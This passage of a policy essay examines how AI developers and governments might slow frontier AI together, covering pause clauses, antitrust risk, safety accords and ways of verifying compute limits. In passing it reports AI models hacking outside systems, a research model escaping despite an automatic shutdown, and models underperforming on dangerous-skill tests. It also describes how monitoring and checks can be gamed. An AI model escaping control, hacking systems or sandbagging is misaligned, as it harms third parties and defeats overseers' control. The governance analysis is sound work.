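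Before using this clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, say publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. Even so, a careless competitor can now lower the standard for a careful one. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of process, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

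Anthropic's new condition closely resembles the race model, in which only a team with a lead can take precautions without losing the race. It is also a reasonable response to the earlier calculation, in which a developer that waited alone increased the total risk. Its weakness is that the company decides for itself whether it is leading. When two companies are almost level, each can believe the other is ahead, so neither has to stop.

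The written promises still had some effect in 2026. OpenAI followed its policy when Astra reached the threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A conditional promise is better than none, because competitors can see from it that their restraint would be matched.

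*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the companies underestimate what one of them could achieve by pausing. Its main example is Claude Mythos, whose skill at hacking alarmed governments and led the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency to call for a German AI safety institute. According to the post, a leading company that stopped work because it feared its own model could have a similar effect. This is plausible, and the race model leaves it out because it contains no government. But OpenAI's second pause in three months did not persuade Trump that AI companies should slow down.

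### What the staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by late August, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*.

The letter asked for the means for employers to slow down together, not for any of them to stop alone. Companies would need those means before they could rely on each other's promises. Anthropic had made a similar point in June, writing that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI work (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

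Staff also have some influence over their own companies, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a joint pause after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. This is the same pressure that Amodei describes in recruitment, but it comes from existing staff. It will probably weaken as AI does more of the research, because losing staff will then do a company less harm.

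### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

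The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to limit what they produce, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal in itself, because it works like a cartel. If four companies agreed to release no new models for six months, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the existing ones.

Good intentions are a weak defence under American antitrust law for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that a professional body can't justify restricting competition by arguing that it is unsafe. AI companies that agreed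 to slow down would be making a similar argument, though about a much larger danger.

The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies may legally act alike if each decides for itself, so a public statement of support doesn't by itself prove an agreement. They may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. But a joint pause of the kind Altman discussed with his staff would be much riskier, and a company that loses a private antitrust case has to pay three times the damages.

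Altman is right that much safety work can go ahead without an agreement. A developer doesn't need its competitors' permission to monitor its models or publish its methods. The legal risk is greatest for agreements about the pace of development, which would help most according to the race model.

In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts asked about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what the government was likely to prosecute, but private customers could still sue them, as the subscribers did in September. Congress could go further and give companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangerous behaviour by AI models, as it did in 2015 for information about cyber threats.

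An exemption for agreements about pace would be harder to justify. Companies could use it to delay a cheaper product or keep out a new competitor, and say they had acted for safety. Legislation like Amodei's avoids this problem if a public agency sets the limits, because companies that obey the same law don't need a deal with each other.

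## Can a political agreement on AI be checked?

A company that slows down under a law needs to know that its rivals are obeying it too. In the race model, both teams preferred complete safety, but the second team would have cheated unless someone stopped it. An agreement therefore needs something inspectors can measure, access to the places where they must measure it, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

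### What governments and companies have agreed

By early December 2026 there were two voluntary declarations, one law in force and three major proposals in the US Congress.

| | Who must comply | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six American companies, by their own promise | Staff, an outside auditor and a board committee, all chosen by the company | No stated penalty |
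| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, by their own promise | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No stated penalty |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible limits on sales |
| Proposals in the US Congress | Frontier developers, if one becomes law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government could block a dangerous model |

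President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

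1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The second layer depends on managers listening to the team. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

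The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the companies "will aim to" hold the board committee's first compliance review by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

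Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge the audit because each company sets its own standards. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, companies can apparently also choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

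David Sacks considers the accord a success. According to Basu, Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He had already told CBS News that it was up to developers to make their technology safe. On this view, there is no reason to wait for an international agreement, because a company can hire an auditor without China's consent. The speed of the accord supports his view, since the signatories had dated commitments within about nine weeks, while the United States and the Soviet Union took six years to negotiate their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

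This is a good argument for precautions that a company can take alone. It doesn't help with the pace of development, because one company's restraint can increase the danger if a less careful rival takes the lead. The accord sets no limit on pace, and OpenAI's auditor can't tell Anthropic what a Chinese developer is doing. Amodei, who also signed the accord, called it only "a start".

Sacks would rely on product liability to punish carelessness, and Constantin notes that Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. American courts may also add some pressure: Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. But those plaintiffs allege a breach of computer-fraud law, and a broken promise that harmed nobody would be much harder to take to court.

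### Paris, Brussels and Congress

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes advanced AI as a common responsibility. Government.nl's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promise outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

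An inspector could at least test a promised shutdown mechanism. In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when a research model escaped. An inspector who staged an escape beforehand might have found the fault, but the Paris Call doesn't require anyone to run such a test.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four with a penalty already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

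P × F > G

where P is the chance of being caught, F the fine and G what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine is €1.2 billion. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the expected fine is €240 million, and a company that could save €500 million by skipping a precaution would come out ahead. Raising the chance to 50 per cent would make the expected fine €600 million and remove the profit. Better checking can therefore do the work of a bigger fine.

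After the break-ins during Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has no power over the stage of development at which the break-ins happened.

The newsletter Transformer compared three US proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place.

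- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

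Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic released its last two frontier models ten weeks apart, and at that rate it would release seven more before then.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into AI models because they are so complex. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

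Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what their outside evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

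OpenAI's power to redact could matter a great deal, because nearly everything about how a company trains a frontier model is confidential. An assessor could report that a safeguard was inadequate but have to omit the details others need to judge that claim. Even a short delay can make a report less useful. If a company replaces its model every ten weeks, a report held back for two months may describe a model that few people still use.

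Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks all year. METR has more freedom in one way, because bank examiners generally have to keep their findings secret. But examiners work for the government. A bank can't choose them or send them away, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR has to persuade Anthropic, and nothing in American law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

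Still, employee-like access is a big improvement on reading a company's own report, as METR did in August. An insider can ask whether a safeguard is switched on everywhere, and so could catch faults like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. If companies agreed to a waiting period, evaluators could also check that a company was keeping to it by looking at which model its researchers were using.

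Evaluators who work by invitation don't solve the problem of verification between hostile states. China would have little reason to believe a report by Americans whom an American company had invited in, and the United States would have little reason to believe a Chinese equivalent. Each side would want its own inspectors, or international ones, and they would need to check a quantity that both sides could measure.

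### What should an agreement limit?

Altman and Brockman's suggestion, which came from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It takes little effort to calculate. Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these give the whole text a probability of 1/256. The perplexity is

(1/256)^(−1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

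The argument for this measure is that setting a minimum perplexity would limit the unwritten reasoning that makes models harder to monitor. Inspectors could also apply the measure early, by testing a base model on a secret text before the developer starts post-training.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it.

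A developer could make a model look weaker on a perplexity test by moving half of its predicted probability to meaningless tokens that never occur in the text. Each probability of 1/2 would become 1/4, and the perplexity would rise from 2 to 4. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, so the developer could restore the original predictions with a line of code.

Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If a developer splits the same text into two long tokens instead of four short ones, and the model still gives the whole text a probability of 1/256, its perplexity is 16 instead of 4. Inspectors could deal with this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token. To catch the first trick, they would have to examine the model's code and parameters, which companies guard closely.

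Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways that perplexity largely misses. This is the most serious objection, because the limit is intended to keep models easy to monitor, and more reinforcement learning could make them harder to monitor. Wang's team at OpenAI found that such training can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

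Tests of dangerous skills come closer to what people fear, but a model can underperform in them, and rival governments could argue over every score. Compute is further from the danger and easier to measure. It takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter to train a standard language model on one token, so the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The EU already uses this measure. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

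Inspectors can estimate the compute used to train a model without seeing the model, from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the same amount of compute produces better models every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after four years under a fixed limit, developers could train models that would have needed 64 times as much compute at the start. AI that speeds up AI research would make the limit outdated sooner. Governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict research into better training methods.

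### Counting and locating chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would regulate AI through computing power. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Llama 2 used, and post-training above 10²³. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

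An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might average 40 per cent of that. Reaching the limit therefore takes

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need five years, which is why MIRI can leave small groups alone. A thousand chips would need only 29 days.

The first step is to count the chips, which is easiest at the factory because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the world's leading AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory they need. Inspectors at these plants could record the serial number of each new chip for a small fraction of its price. Inspectors would also need access to plants in China, which makes AI chips too.

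Counting the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Governments had failed to track exports even while trying to restrict them.

Even a small error in the count can leave enough uncounted chips to cheat on the treaty. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors missed 1 per cent of them. If someone gathered those 100,000 chips in one place, they could reach the treaty's limit in about seven hours.

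The limit is low partly for this reason. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips would exceed it within a month but would complete only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If models become dangerous only at much larger scales, a treaty can tolerate some small-scale cheating. But better training methods also reduce this margin, so a hidden cluster that is harmless one year might be dangerous a few years later.

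Chips can also report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance is at most

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not have replied in under 30 milliseconds.

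Locating chips remotely is close to working today. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to do it. The method is also cheap, because recent chips already contain the cryptographic keys it needs. It fails if someone moves a key to a different device or unplugs the chip. An unplugged chip can't train anything, but inspectors have to work out whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken, in storage, or running without an outside connection.

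### Inspecting data centres

The next step is to find the data centers. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws around 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them uses about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. It needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Governments can already find most sites of this size.

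A site with 1,000 chips draws only 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories, so satellites would be of little use in finding it. Inspectors would have to rely on chip counts, purchase records and tips from employees. A cheat could also spread chips over many small sites. Training used to require very fast connections between all the chips, but in 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. In an experiment with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. Progress like this is why the draft treaty bans research that makes verification harder.

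Inside a declared site, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register and look for unlisted rooms and cables. This requires no new technology, and nuclear inspections suggest it would be affordable. In the early 2020s, the International Atomic Energy Agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards covering more than a thousand nuclear facilities and other locations, while a single large AI data centre costs billions. The main obstacle is permission, because no international inspector has a right to enter a data centre in the United States or China.

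### Checking what the chips did

A visitor to a data centre sees racks of humming machines and can't tell whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to check the work itself. One procedure goes like this:

1. Before training, the developer gives inspectors a cryptographic hash of its code and data. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the original, but it changes if anyone alters a single character.
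2. During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each copy.
3. Afterwards, inspectors pick some intervals at random. They load the copy from the start of each one, rerun the declared training on trusted chips, and check that they arrive at the next copy.
4. They add up the declared work and compare it with what all the chips at the site could have done in that time.

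The third step needs relatively few reruns. If the developer lied about a share q of the intervals, about 3/q random checks will expose the lie with 95 per cent probability. This formula rearranges the 3/n rule for testing. With 1,000 intervals and lies in 10 per cent of them, 30 checks are enough, adding 3 per cent to the cost of the training run. If the lies are in 2 per cent of the intervals, finding them takes 150 checks and adds 15 per cent.

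The fourth step catches work that the developer never declared, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. The declared work accounts for 95 per cent of that, and the developer says the chips were idle or under repair for the other 45,000 chip-days. Those chip-days would be enough for a training run one and a half times the treaty's limit.

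Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested methods of this kind on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Rival states have never used them on a frontier model. One difficulty is that two runs of the same training can end with slightly different parameters, because chips round off numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors must therefore allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that allowance.

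Secrecy is a harder problem. To rerun the training, inspectors need the developer's data and parameters, which are worth billions of dollars and would be a target for theft by a rival state. The two sides could build a sealed facility where a computer reruns the training and reports only "match" or "no match". But they would first have to agree on whose chips to use, and each side would suspect the other's chips of having hidden flaws. Examining the finished chips may not settle that suspicion. Goldwasser and colleagues' results on undetectable backdoors suggest why, although they concern trained models rather than chips.

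Training is also hard to tell apart from answering customers' requests. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like serving customers. An inspector who measured only power use or network traffic might confuse the two.

### Building the checks into hardware

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if the chip kept an accurate record of its work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), including Ammann and Dalrymple, propose a way to do this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip and monitor its use, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The processor could report that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the data or the model. It could also enforce the limit by stopping the run. The design would be open source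 so that each side could check it for backdoors.

This would help with the problem Ammann raised about mathematical proofs, that a valid certificate for one program doesn't show that a company is running that program. The device could sign a statement of which program it had run, and inspectors could compare the statement with the certificate.

Nobody uses such a device on a large scale. A new chip usually takes years to design, and the millions of chips already in data centres would keep working in the meantime. Some existing chips can sign statements about their software, but this has proved a poor defence against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. They could then also defeat Nvidia's protections for AI work.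 A government that wanted to cheat could spend far more than $1,000.

A chip that can disable itself also looks like a weapon to the country that buys it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. China is unlikely to accept American chips with a built-in limit unless its own engineers can verify that the chips have no hidden controls beyond that limit, and the United States would want the same assurance about Chinese chips.

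Because each method has weaknesses, Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend using several together in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They conclude that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that engineers still have to build some of the technology and test it against determined attackers.

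Whistleblowing is the cheapest of these and is possible now. A secret training run needs skilled staff, any of whom could report it. Whistleblowers might also expose banned research, which may need no large cluster and leave no trace for satellites or chips to record. Whistleblowing is least likely to work in countries that imprison people for talking to foreigners, and inspectors would need it most in those countries.

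MIRI acknowledges that its treaty would have drawbacks beyond the inspections. People would lose benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and verification could leak secrets. MIRI also sees some risk that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, though less than on the present course. It still considers the treaty worthwhile because it thinks racing to superintelligence is even more dangerous, a judgement that someone who sees less danger would not share.

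### How inspectors counted missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

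Even this treaty needed special equipment. It banned the Soviet Union from making the SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked similar from outside. American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. Engineers built an X-ray machine that could image a section of a missile inside its canister, so the inspectors could confirm that it was an SS-25 without taking it apart.

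Inspectors of AI would face the Votkinsk problem everywhere, because permitted and forbidden activities use the same chips. Unlike an SS-20, which was always a weapon, a data centre can serve hospitals in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, and X-raying its chips would not reveal the difference. Checks on workloads therefore matter a great deal, and they need far more engineering than counting hardware does.

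An AI model is also harder to track than a missile, which stays where it is until somebody moves it and doesn't gain range after an inspector has listed it. A model's parameters fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who holds them can make another copy in hours. Inspectors can watch a developer delete a model but can't prove that no copy remains. Under an AI treaty, they would therefore have to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes, whereas the missile treaty could start by removing weapons that already existed.

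Inspectors of AI would have some advantages over missile inspectors. Large data centres are harder to hide than mobile missiles, and only a handful of factories make advanced chips. Developers can also use hashes to commit to a record without showing it to anyone, while missile inspectors had no equivalent for the inside of a warhead.

Inspections under the missile treaty stopped in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States spent five years trying to change Russia's position, then withdrew in 2019. It had no court that could fine Russia, and its strongest remedy was to stop complying itself.

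States that signed an AI treaty would probably be in the same position, but they would have less time. A country that secretly builds a few missiles gains little in the first month. A country that diverted 100,000 H100s from a declared data centre could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in about 29 days. Inspectors who came once a year would probably arrive after it had copied the finished model. Weekly visits or permanent monitors might catch the training run while other governments could still demand that it stop.
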